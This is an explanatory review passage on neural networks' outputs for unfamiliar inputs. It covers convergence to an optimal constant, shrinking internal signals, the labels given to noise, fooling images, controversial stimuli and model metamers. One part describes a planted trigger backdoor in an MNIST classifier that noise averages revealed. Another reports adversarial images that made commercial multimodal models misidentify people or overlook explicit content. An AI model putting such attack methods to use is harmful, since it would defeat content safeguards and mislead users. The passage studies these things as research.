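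Confidence is low because the training classes are balanced. If 90% of the training images were ships, the optimal constant solution would give "ship" a probability of 90%, and a network whose outputs approached it would make high-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Under squared error, the optimal constant is the average training label. Some networks output a mean and a standard deviation, and are trained with a loss based on the Gaussian distribution. Their optimal constant is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, the optimal constant is the average age in the training set, with an error margin as wide as the spread of those ages.

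### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, five times each, and then tested them on less familiar data. The test data included artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, subtypes of animals and objects absent from training, blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other customers. They trained the networks with cross-entropy to predict classes, squared error to predict rewards, or the Gaussian loss to predict numbers.

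A linear classifier can measure how unfamiliar a set of test images is. It is trained to tell the test images from the training images, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet. The score is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer for the test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separated. A high score does not always mean that the images are hard to label. A test set of only white cats would score highly if the training cats came in many colours, but the model being tested might still label them well.

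For classifiers, the distance from the constant is the KL divergence between the output probabilities and the class frequencies, averaged over the test set. With ten balanced classes, the distance is 2.30 at 100% confidence, 1.76 at 90%, 0.51 at 50% and zero at 10%, if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

The distance between the outputs and the constant generally fell as the score rose, for all three losses and across the datasets. The outputs probably don't all shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs, because the networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted larger standard deviations on those inputs.

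The evidence for transformers is weaker than for convolutional networks. Kang and colleagues used a transformer for only one of the eight datasets, the product reviews, and tested the transformer only on new reviews that it had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could produce some of the effect even on familiar reviews.

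The rule also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues applied worst-case perturbations to MNIST images and found that the outputs were farther from the constant than they were for ordinary test images. The internal signals were stronger than usual in every layer. Such perturbations probably work by pushing the signal in directions to which the weights respond strongly.

Random noise can also move outputs away from the constant. In the network that estimated age from faces, blur moved the outputs towards the constant, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away. The predicted ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they did not test this explanation.

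### How the signal shrinks

A layer multiplies its incoming values $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds constants called biases, and then applies a function such as ReLU. Kang and colleagues' explanation starts with the product $W\phi$. After training, $W$ responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest. The values of $\phi$ for training images lie mostly along the strong directions, while those for unfamiliar images overlap less with these directions.

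Suppose that a matrix multiplies the part of $\phi$ along one direction by 2 and the rest by 0.1, and that $\phi$ has a length of 10. If 90% of the squared length lies along the strong direction, the length of the product is

$$\sqrt{100\,(0.9 \times 2^2 + 0.1 \times 0.1^2)} \approx 19.0.$$

If only 20% lies along it, the result is about 9.0. The two inputs to the layer are equally long, but one output is less than half as long as the other. If this happened in three successive layers, the signal from the unfamiliar image would be about a tenth as strong.

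Kang and colleagues measured both effects in a four-layer network tested on rotated MNIST digits and a 20-layer network tested on noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of $\phi$ lay along the strong directions of the next weight matrix. The average squared length of $W\phi$ also fell in the later layers, and it fell more with each layer. They found the same pattern in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

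The effect also appeared in networks with batch or layer normalisation. Normalisation can reset the length of $\phi$, but it does not ensure that $\phi$ overlaps with the next weight matrix, so their product can still shrink.

As the signal weakens, the biases account for more of the output. To see what the biases produce on their own, Kang and colleagues set the signal entering one of the last layers to zero. The output was close to the optimal constant solution for networks trained with either cross-entropy or squared error.

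Measurements of biases in other classifiers fit this result. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, report that the final-layer bias vectors of several CIFAR and ImageNet networks had lengths between 0.05 and 0.35. With ten classes and a bias vector of length 0.35, the largest confidence possible when the last features are all zero is

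$$\frac{e^{0.369}}{e^{0.369} + 9} \approx 13.8\%.$$

Here 0.369 is the largest gap that a bias vector of that length allows between one class and nine others with equal values. The output would therefore be close to 10% for every class.

Shrinking changes the confidence much more easily than it changes the label. The table shows a case where one of ten classes leads the others by 6 logits at full signal strength and the biases are equal.

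| Remaining signal | Lead in logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 97.8% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 69.1% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 33.2% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 16.8% |
| 0% | 0.0 | 10.0% |

The same class has the highest probability in every row except the last, where all ten are tied. A classifier can therefore still label a noisy image correctly, but with much lower confidence. If the noise changes the signal's direction as well as its strength, a different class may have the highest probability, and knowing that the output is near the constant isn't enough to tell which one.

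This account is compatible with the earlier finding that first-layer weights orthogonal to the training data keep their random starting values and pass noise on. Kang and colleagues saw the signal shrink in later layers, so noise can enter a network at full strength and then weaken on its way to the output.

### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues also studied the mechanism mathematically in ReLU networks without biases,

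$$f(x) = W_L\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{L-1} \cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\big),$$

with two classes and inputs of length at most 1. They assume gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a loss that keeps rewarding larger outputs, as cross-entropy does. Such training tends towards the smallest weights that fit every example by a fixed margin, a limit that real training runs may not reach.

One result gives a lower limit on the average strength of the internal signals for familiar inputs, provided that the network fits a large enough training set. Another concerns unfamiliar inputs. In deep and wide networks, the argument goes, each weight matrix comes close to responding to a single direction. If the part of the signal along that direction has an average length of at most $\epsilon$ in any layer, the average size of the output is at most of the order of

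$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where $C_0$ limits the product of the layers' largest amplifications and $C_2$ is another constant.

This bound is weak because no input of length at most 1 can produce an output above $C_0$, and the bound approaches $C_0(1+\epsilon)$ as the number of layers $L$ grows and the second term in the brackets approaches 1. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar inputs miss the preferred direction, which Kang and colleagues support with measurements but do not prove. The evidence that signals shrink therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

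The analysis of the biases adds a single constant to the output and shows that training makes this constant proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples with the smallest margin. If these examples are evenly divided between the classes, the constant is zero, which is also the optimal constant solution for balanced classes. If most of them are from one class, the constant favours that class even when the full training set is balanced.

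### Choosing a loss that makes the constant cautious

A designer can choose what the constant output means. Kang and colleagues consider a classifier that may decline to answer. It earns +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a class has probability $p$ of being correct, choosing it has an expected reward of

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

so answering is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds 80%.

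Instead of class probabilities, the network learns to predict the reward for each possible action under squared error, and a simple rule picks the action with the highest prediction. The optimal constant solution is then the average reward of each action. With ten balanced classes, choosing any fixed class earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

on average, while abstaining earns 0. The constant answer is to abstain.

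The network can abstain before its output reaches the constant. If the predicted reward for the leading class is 1 on a clean image, and noise moves it a fraction $t$ of the way towards −3.5, the prediction becomes $1 - 4.5t$. This falls below zero, where the network switches to abstaining, once $t$ exceeds 0.22. A network that predicts class probabilities does not make this switch, because "abstain" is never the correct label of a training image.

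Whether this approach leads the network to abstain depends on the class frequencies. If 90% of the training images were ships, always choosing "ship" would give an average reward of 0.5. A network close to its optimal constant solution would then classify unfamiliar inputs as ships instead of abstaining.

On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while standard classifiers did not abstain. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks' advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Their rewards were also fairly close to those of a reference method that used the unfamiliar images to correct its probabilities.

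The experiment does not compare the method with an ordinary classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%. Such a classifier would also abstain more often as its confidence fell, so the results do not show how much of the advantage comes from predicting rewards. Kang and colleagues present the method as an illustration and say that better ones probably exist.

### Why confidence can also approach 1

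Hein and colleagues' theorem, that confidence tends to 1 as an input grows, applies to many of the same kinds of network. In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues assigned the two results to different settings. They expect outputs to grow without limit when a network has no normalisation layers and predicts an unbounded number from a few input values. They think softmax outputs, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs make convergence to a constant more likely.

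This division suits networks that predict numbers, but it does not resolve the conflict for classifiers. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, but when the classes are balanced, a probability that approaches 1 moves away from the optimal constant solution. Hein and colleagues' theorem covers softmax outputs, inputs of any dimension and batch normalisation.

The conflict disappears if we separate the size of an input from its content. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(ax) = a f(x)$ for any positive $a$, so

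$$f(x) = \|x\|\; f\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

The direction $x/\|x\|$ represents the content of the image, apart from its overall intensity. Replacing a photograph with unfamiliar content of the same norm changes the factor that depends on this direction, and that factor can become small. Scaling an image up changes only the norm $\|x\|$, which can grow without limit.

Suppose a classifier's top logit exceeds nine equal logits by 6 on a photograph and by 0.6 on an unfamiliar image with the same norm. Its confidence is then 97.8% on the photograph and 16.8% on the unfamiliar image. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 10 raises the logit gap to 6 and the confidence to 97.8%, and multiplying it by 20 raises the confidence to 99.99%. Biases in real networks make this scaling inexact, but their relative influence generally falls as the input grows.

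Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident on valid noise images than on test images, but scaling up the noise made it almost certain. Even without scaling, its confidence on noise stayed far above the constant of 10%, so outputs can move towards the constant without coming close to it.

An output can also level off at a constant other than the optimal one. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the optimal constant is 3, the average of $x^2$ over the training range. The output stops growing because the units are bounded, but it approaches the optimal constant only if the signal fades and the biases encode the average label.

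Rocha and colleagues add that convergence can be more dangerous than unlimited growth, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurdly large number. This concern applies mainly to predicted quantities such as age, since a classifier with balanced classes has visibly low confidence when its output is near the constant.

### Networks in which the pattern is weaker

Later work has found evidence of the shrinking signal in some networks but not in others. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two features before its final layer, so they could plot them directly. In the plot, photographs of house numbers from SVHN lay closer to the origin than the CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 features at that point, so the plot may exaggerate the pattern.

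In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 networks trained on ImageNet and concluded that unfamiliar images do not generally have shorter feature vectors. They note that much of the earlier evidence came from simple networks trained for a very long time. In many of the networks they studied, vector length varied widely between and within classes, so a short vector was not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar image. However, plain black or single-colour images did often produce short vectors.

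Variations in the length of feature vectors interfere with a common method for detecting unfamiliar images, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. The method tends to assign small distances to images with short feature vectors, so it accepts them as familiar. Müller and Hein divided every feature vector by its length before measuring the distance. Across 44 networks, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 42.5% to 34.9%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images.

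The improvement was larger for simple synthetic images. The method was counted as failing on a type of image if it accepted at least 10% of the images of that type. Before the change, it failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 types in three networks. Afterwards it failed on none. The direction of the features thus distinguished these images from familiar ones even where the length was misleading.

This means that short features cannot serve as general evidence for the mechanism Kang and colleagues propose. It does not directly refute them, because they measured the product $W\phi$, not the length of $\phi$, and a long feature vector can still overlap little with the next weight matrix.

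Unfamiliar objects may also have the features that a classifier uses to recognize its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because training did not require the network to tell them apart. A detector based on distances between features ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. In such cases, there is little reason to expect the signal to shrink.

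### Tabular models that average their examples

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe another route to a constant in models for tables of data. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, is a transformer trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. To make a prediction, it takes a whole table of labelled examples together with a new row, without any further training. Its attention layers compare the new row with the labelled ones and form a weighted average of their internal values. Labelled row $j$ receives the weight

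$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

where $s_j$ is a score for its similarity to the new row.

Suppose there are 100 labelled rows. If one scores 8 and the others score 0, it receives 96.8% of the weight, so the result depends strongly on the new row. If all scores are equal, each labelled row receives 1%, and the result is the plain average of the table. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the scores become equal for new rows very far from the labelled data, so all such rows produce the same internal features. The signal remains but no longer carries information about the input, whereas in the account of Kang and colleagues it vanishes.

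The argument holds only if the scores are nearly equal, and distance alone does not guarantee that. Each score is the product of the new row's internal vector with that of a labelled row, so multiplying the new row's vector by 20 multiplies every score by 20. If one labelled row has a score of 0.5 and 99 others have scores of 0, the first row's weight rises from 1.6% to 99.6% after this scaling. As with ReLU networks, unfamiliar content and large size can have opposite effects, unless normalisation removes the difference in size.

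Nguyen and colleagues describe complete collapse as an idealised limit. Their derivation assumes a single attention layer, while real PFNs have many, and it does not cover moderate changes in the data. They also proved a theorem about detecting harmful changes, which assumes that the features of shifted and familiar rows are nearly perpendicular. None of the ten datasets they checked met this condition.

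They found better support for a partial separation. Their detection method briefly retrains a PFN's output layers to contradict the model's predictions on new rows while still labelling familiar rows correctly. These two goals interfere less if the new rows have different internal features from the familiar ones. On nine of the ten datasets, they interfered less for shifted rows than for additional familiar rows.

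## Labels given to noise images and unfamiliar objects

A network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs may approach the optimal constant solution. With balanced classes, that constant favours no label, but the classifier still has to return one. To find out which labels it returns, researchers give a trained classifier inputs that belong to none of its classes. No label is correct for these inputs, so they count how often each one appears. A network that spread the inputs evenly over ten classes would assign 10% of them to each class.

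### One label for almost all static

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million white-noise images to a small convolutional network that correctly classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits. The network labelled most of the noise images as 8s.

*What do CNN neurons learn* (Dai, 2020) found a stronger preference for one class in networks trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes labelled nearly all noise images as birds. Networks trained on just two classes also favoured one class. One trained on cats and dogs labelled 100% of the noise as cats, and one trained on airplanes and dogs labelled 99.7% of it as airplanes.

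Other CIFAR-10 networks have given similar results. Somepalli and colleagues' DenseNet also labelled noise images as birds, although their vision transformer did not. The network in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026) put all noise images into three classes (bird, deer and frog in CIFAR-10's usual numbering) and spread photographs of unfamiliar objects more evenly over the ten classes. Its training set included noise images, so it may not represent ordinarily trained networks.

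Borji and Lin tested several ImageNet networks, each with 1,000 classes, on a million images of faintly structured noise. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put every image into a single class, while ResNet-152 used 436 classes. Image size may have contributed to these results, because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224.

### Recovering a template from noise

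Noise can also reveal what a classifier responds to. Borji and Lin borrowed a technique from research on human vision, in which an observer looks for a faint pattern in noise over many trials. The experimenter then averages the noise separately for each answer. Features that made the observer more likely to give an answer remain in the average for that answer, and the rest cancels out.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why this works. Let the classifier return +1 when $w \cdot x > 0$, and let $x$ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The label depends only on the part of $x$ along $w$, so the parts at right angles to $w$ average to zero. The mean of all noise inputs labelled +1 is therefore

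$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid w \cdot x > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} \approx 0.80\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

which points exactly along the weights.

In the linear model trained on the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the second weight can't be inferred from how the model labels clean inputs, because their second coordinate is always 0. If that weight is 2, the noise inputs labelled +1 average to $(0.36\sigma, 0.71\sigma)$, and dividing the second coordinate by the first gives the weight.

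Revealing a template by averaging takes a moderate number of noise images. An average of $n$ images with $d$ pixels has a random error of length about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. For MNIST-sized images, this error is $0.89\sigma$ with 1,000 images and $0.28\sigma$ with 10,000, while the template has length $0.80\sigma$. Borji and Lin found that the averages began to resemble digits with 10,000 noise images in total.

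With a million images, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back into the network, it labelled them all as expected except the average for 8, which it labelled 2. The linear model suggests this happened because the class that receives the most noise has the faintest template. If a class receives 90% of the noise, its average lies only about $0.2\sigma$ from the average of all noise, compared with about $2.7\sigma$ for a class that receives 1%.

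Borji and Lin measured how much information the templates contain by using them to classify test images. Each image got the label of the template that matched it best.

| Templates | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Averages of the real training images | 63.1% | 28.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The CIFAR-10 templates looked nothing like the objects, yet they classified almost as well as averages of real photographs. Noise averages from logistic regression, a linear classifier, did not resemble digits either, but they scored 47.6% on MNIST. How closely a template resembles its class is therefore a poor measure of how much information it holds about that class. An average captures only the linear part of what a network computes, so the gap between 25.8% and the network's own 99.2% is expected.

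Borji and Lin drew a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those images as 1. The resulting network classified clean digits almost perfectly, but it labelled any zero with the cross as 1. Testing on clean images did not reveal this behaviour, but the noise averages did, with a strong spot exactly where the cross had been.

### Why one class wins

A classifier can give almost all noise images the same label even when its confidence is barely above chance. Let the lead be the favoured class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the lead is roughly Gaussian across noise images, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the classifier assigns the favoured class to a share $\Phi(\mu/s)$ of them. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $s = 0.03$, that share is 99.96%. If there are ten classes and the other nine have equal logits, a lead of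 0.1 gives a confidence of only 10.9%, compared with 10% for a uniform guess.

The ratio $\mu/s$ is often large because noise images are so alike. Suppose the lead is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Let the weights have an average of 0.01 and a root mean square of 0.1, so that positive and negative weights nearly balance. Then

$$\mu = 0.5 \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 15.4, \qquad s \approx 0.29 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.6.$$

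The lead is almost ten standard deviations above zero, so every noise image gets the same label. It is this large because the average grey level contributes to it in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random variation contributes only in proportion to the square root of that number.

This explains why a single class can win, but not which one. Dai first guessed that the biases in the final layer determine the class, since static contains no recognisable features and so might activate none of the network's filters. But two checks showed that bird did not have the largest bias and that the noise contributed substantially to the logits. In this network, the signal had evidently not faded as it does in Kang and colleagues' account.

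The architecture may also favour certain labels. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* (2024) that many networks favour one class before any training. ReLU units never output negative values, so each has a positive average over all inputs. The random weights of the next layer turn these averages into a fixed advantage for one class. Tanh units, whose outputs are positive as often as negative, produce no such advantage when the inputs are also centred on zero.

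For very wide, fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs and zero biases, we can calculate the size of the effect. Let $r$ be the cosine similarity between the last hidden layer's values for two unrelated inputs. A value of 0 means that they are perpendicular, and 1 that they point the same way. The mean lead, typically, is then $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ times the lead's standard deviation across inputs. One ReLU layer gives $r = 1/\pi \approx 0.32$, and each further layer changes it to

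$$r' = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2} + (\pi - \arccos r)\,r}{\pi}.$$

With two classes and a typical draw of starting weights, a network assigns 75% of inputs to the favoured class if it has one hidden layer, 84% if it has two and 99.5% if it has ten. This agrees with Francazi and colleagues' result that depth amplifies the preference but cannot create it.

The effect also occurs with real photographs. An untrained two-layer convolutional network with ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, usually gave nearly all cat and dog photographs the same label. With tanh and average pooling, an even split between the two labels was the most common result.

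Training has to remove this preference on ordinary images. If the $K$ classes are equally common and the network gives its favourite class a share $G$ of the images, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \left(G - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With two classes and $G = 90\%$, accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Francazi and colleagues found that networks with a stronger initial preference took longer to lose it. However, the training data contains no noise images, so the loss does not directly remove the preference on noise.

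A network's initial preference for one class could help explain why noise gets a single label, but it cannot easily explain why that label is "bird", because different starting weights favour different classes. Dai retrained the ResNet-18 from new starting weights and also trained a VGG-16, and both networks still labelled the noise as birds. Dai concluded that the choice of label probably comes from the dataset.

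It is unclear which property of the dataset matters. Dai grouped the original images into clusters and found nothing special about the birds. Dai also suggests that noise resembles the backgrounds behind birds, but this is untested. The two-class results are evidence against a simple version of this idea, because the airplane–dog network labelled noise as airplanes, which usually appear against smooth sky. The images cannot be the whole explanation, because Somepalli and colleagues' transformer learned from the same collection and chose other classes. Borji and Lin suggest that the MNIST network prefers 8 because this digit shares much of its structure with the others.

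### Objects from unseen categories

Photographs of unfamiliar objects contain edges, textures and shapes that a network has learned to use, so the labels it gives them may reflect some similarity to the training classes. Dai's airplane–dog network labelled 95.1% of ships, 88.8% of cars and 86.0% of trucks as airplanes, and 85.6% of horses as dogs. The cat–dog network's labels are harder to interpret. It labelled 72.5% of horses as dogs, but 93.1% of ships and 91.9% of airplanes as cats.

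Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, tested whether a network gives an unfamiliar image the same label as the nearest training image, measured by the straight-line distance between pixel values. They removed one class from the training set, trained a network on the rest and checked which labels it gave to images of the missing class.

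They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn to keep their labels under worst-case perturbations of limited size. One method, AT, trains the network on perturbed images with their original labels. Another, TRADES, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x_i\| \le \rho} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x'),\, f(x_i)\big).$$

The second term, weighted by the constant $\beta$, is the largest change in the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that any perturbation of length up to $\rho$ can cause. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to the class of the nearest training image, averaged over different missing classes. Both methods used $\rho = 2$.

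| Images | Even guessing | Ordinary training | TRADES | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 34% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 5% | 18% | 29% | 26% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

All the networks agreed with the nearest-neighbour rule more often than uniform random guessing would, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Suppose that 60% of images of the digit 4 have a 9 as their nearest neighbour, and that a network labels 60% of the images as 9, with the rest spread evenly over the other digits in both cases. The network and the rule would agree on 38% of images even if the network chose its labels independently of each image's nearest neighbour. Agreement also varied widely between missing digits. An ordinary network agreed with the rule on 76% of the 4s, but another agreed on only 27% of the 1s.

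The difference between training methods is better evidence, because the comparison uses the same images and neighbours. It is also surprising, because adversarial training directly constrains the output only within a short distance of each training image. Yang and colleagues measured how far a worst-case perturbation had to move a training image to change its label. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unfamiliar images were within that distance of their nearest training image. Adversarial training therefore changed labels far outside the area it directly constrains.

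In one comparison with airplanes left out of training, TRADES raised agreement with the nearest class from 36% to 52%, but test accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes fell from 90% to 66%.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on all classes and tested on images with noise, blur, snow and other corruptions. Across all 255 combinations of image collection, corruption and strength, the TRADES networks chose the class of the nearest training image more often than ordinary networks. They did so on average 1.35 times as often on CIFAR-10 and 1.66 times as often on the ImageNet subset.

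Networks were also more likely to label a corrupted image correctly when they assigned it the nearest class. For ordinary networks, the difference was statistically significant in 87 of the 90 CIFAR-10 combinations and 57 of the 75 ImageNet combinations. Yang and colleagues suggest that following the nearest class may therefore be desirable.

However, any two imperfect classifiers tend to agree more often when they are right, because there is one correct label and many wrong ones. Suppose that a network is right on 70% of images and the nearest-neighbour rule on 35%, with independent errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes. The network is then right on

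$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.35}{0.7 \times 0.35 + 0.3 \times 0.65 \times \tfrac19} \approx 92\%$$

of the images on which they agree, and on 62% of the rest. The correlation would appear even if the network made no use of nearness.

Yang and colleagues also proved that choosing the nearest class can require far fewer examples than recognising that an input is unfamiliar. In a one-dimensional case, positive examples usually lie between 1 and 2 and negative ones between −2 and −1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, an example instead lies between 3 and 4, or between −4 and −3. A few dozen examples are enough to label an input of 5.5 as positive. But a learner must have seen the rare examples to know that 5.5 is unfamiliar and 3.5 is not. If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a training set of 100 examples has a 99% chance of containing none of them.

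### Fooling images

Random noise and photographs of unfamiliar objects cover only a small part of the input space. Researchers can find out what else a decision region contains by searching for an image that produces a chosen output. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used such searches in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to find "fooling images", which people cannot recognise but a network labels with high confidence.

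Their main method imitates evolution. A program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly makes random changes to one of these images, and the changed image replaces the stored one for any class in which it scores higher. In one version of the method, the program alters pixels independently, starting from static. In another, it alters a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

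On MNIST, altering individual pixels and generating regular patterns both produced unrecognisable images that a network labelled as each digit with 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, where altering individual pixels for 20,000 rounds gave a median of only 21.6% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports a median of 86.7% for real photographs that the network labelled correctly.

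The patterns often contained a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier only has to learn what separates the classes, so the region of inputs it assigns to a class can extend far beyond the images of that class. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could flag these patterns as unusual.

Part of the effect was specific to a single network. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their starting weights, the second gave 64.4% of the first's fooling images the same label, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. About a fifth of the images received the same label from AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When three networks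 of different architectures were averaged, the search still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retrained the network and searched for new ones. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this did not help, and the network's median confidence on the last round's fooling images was 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network had largely learned to recognise the style of the patterns. It also assigned to the extra class 45 of 70 pictures that were made with the same kind of formula but that people could recognise.

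These searches show that fooling images exist, but they don't measure how common such images are, because a search may find an image that random sampling would almost never produce.

Recent commercial systems are still vulnerable to a related attack that alters recognisable pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to make subtle changes to images, then gave the images to systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or overlook explicit content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

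### Images that make two networks disagree

To help choose between two networks, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that the two label differently. At least one of the networks must be wrong about such an image, and people's answers can indicate which. Ordinary test images are less useful for this because networks with high accuracy mostly give them the same labels, and a fooling image reveals a fault in only one network.

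To find an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3, they maximised the score

$$\min\big\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\big\}.$$

Golan and colleagues searched for images that two networks, A and B, label as different digits. They replaced the softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that a network could detect several digits in an image or none. To find an image that A labels 7 and B labels 3, they started from white noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a score, the minimum of $p_A(7)$, $1 - p_A(3)$, $p_B(3)$ and $1 - p_B(7)$. The score is high only if A detects a 7 but not a 3, and B detects a 3 but not a 7. If $p_A(7) = 0.9$, $p_A(3) = 0.1$, $p_B(3) = 0.8$ and $p_B(7) = 0.3$, the score is 0.7, just below the 0.75 that they required. Somepalli and colleagues also found disagreements between networks, but without searching for them,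 when they plotted the predicted classes on planes through three images.

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models using images synthesised to make pairs of models disagree. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a different digit. A network whose training had included many non-digit images also confidently detected digits in images that looked meaningless to people.

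A generative model best predicted people's ratings. It learns what images of each digit look like and assigns the input to the digit that best accounts for it. When the search targeted images that this model and an ordinary classifier labelled differently, the result was almost always a recognisable digit, and people's judgments matched the generative model's label.

In a second experiment, 60 people judged images from seven CIFAR-10 models. The model that best predicted their judgments was a hybrid, trained both to label images and to estimate how typical they are. On the synthesised images alone, its advantage over adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant.

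The ranking was different on ordinary test images, where conventional classifiers predicted people's answers better than the generative model did on MNIST and better than the hybrid did on CIFAR-10. No model in either experiment predicted people's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

Golan and colleagues used only one trained network for each model, so some of the differences may come from the random seed instead of the method.

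### Images that one network treats as equivalent

Networks can also fail to distinguish images that look completely different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues constructed such images, called model metamers, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded a network's internal values at one stage for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until its values at that stage nearly matched. All later stages then match too, and the network gives both images the same label.

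A linear stage shows how different two such images can be. Suppose the stage computes $Ax$, where $A$ has $m$ rows and $x$ has $d$ pixel values, with $m$ smaller than $d$. If the search starts from noise $z$ and minimises $\|Ax - Ax_0\|^2$ by gradient descent, it ends at

$$x = z + A^{+}(Ax_0 - Az),$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The search changes only the part of the image to which $A$ responds and leaves the rest as noise. With 150,528 pixel values and 2,048 internal values, as in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, about 98.6% of the noise's squared length would typically remain. Gradient descent on weights similarly leaves the orthogonal weights at their starting values.

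People sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks tested, people's accuracy fell with metamers from later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks still recognised these metamers, many of which looked like static, as well as they recognised the originals. The result was similar for networks trained on larger datasets or without labels, and for networks trained to recognise spoken words.

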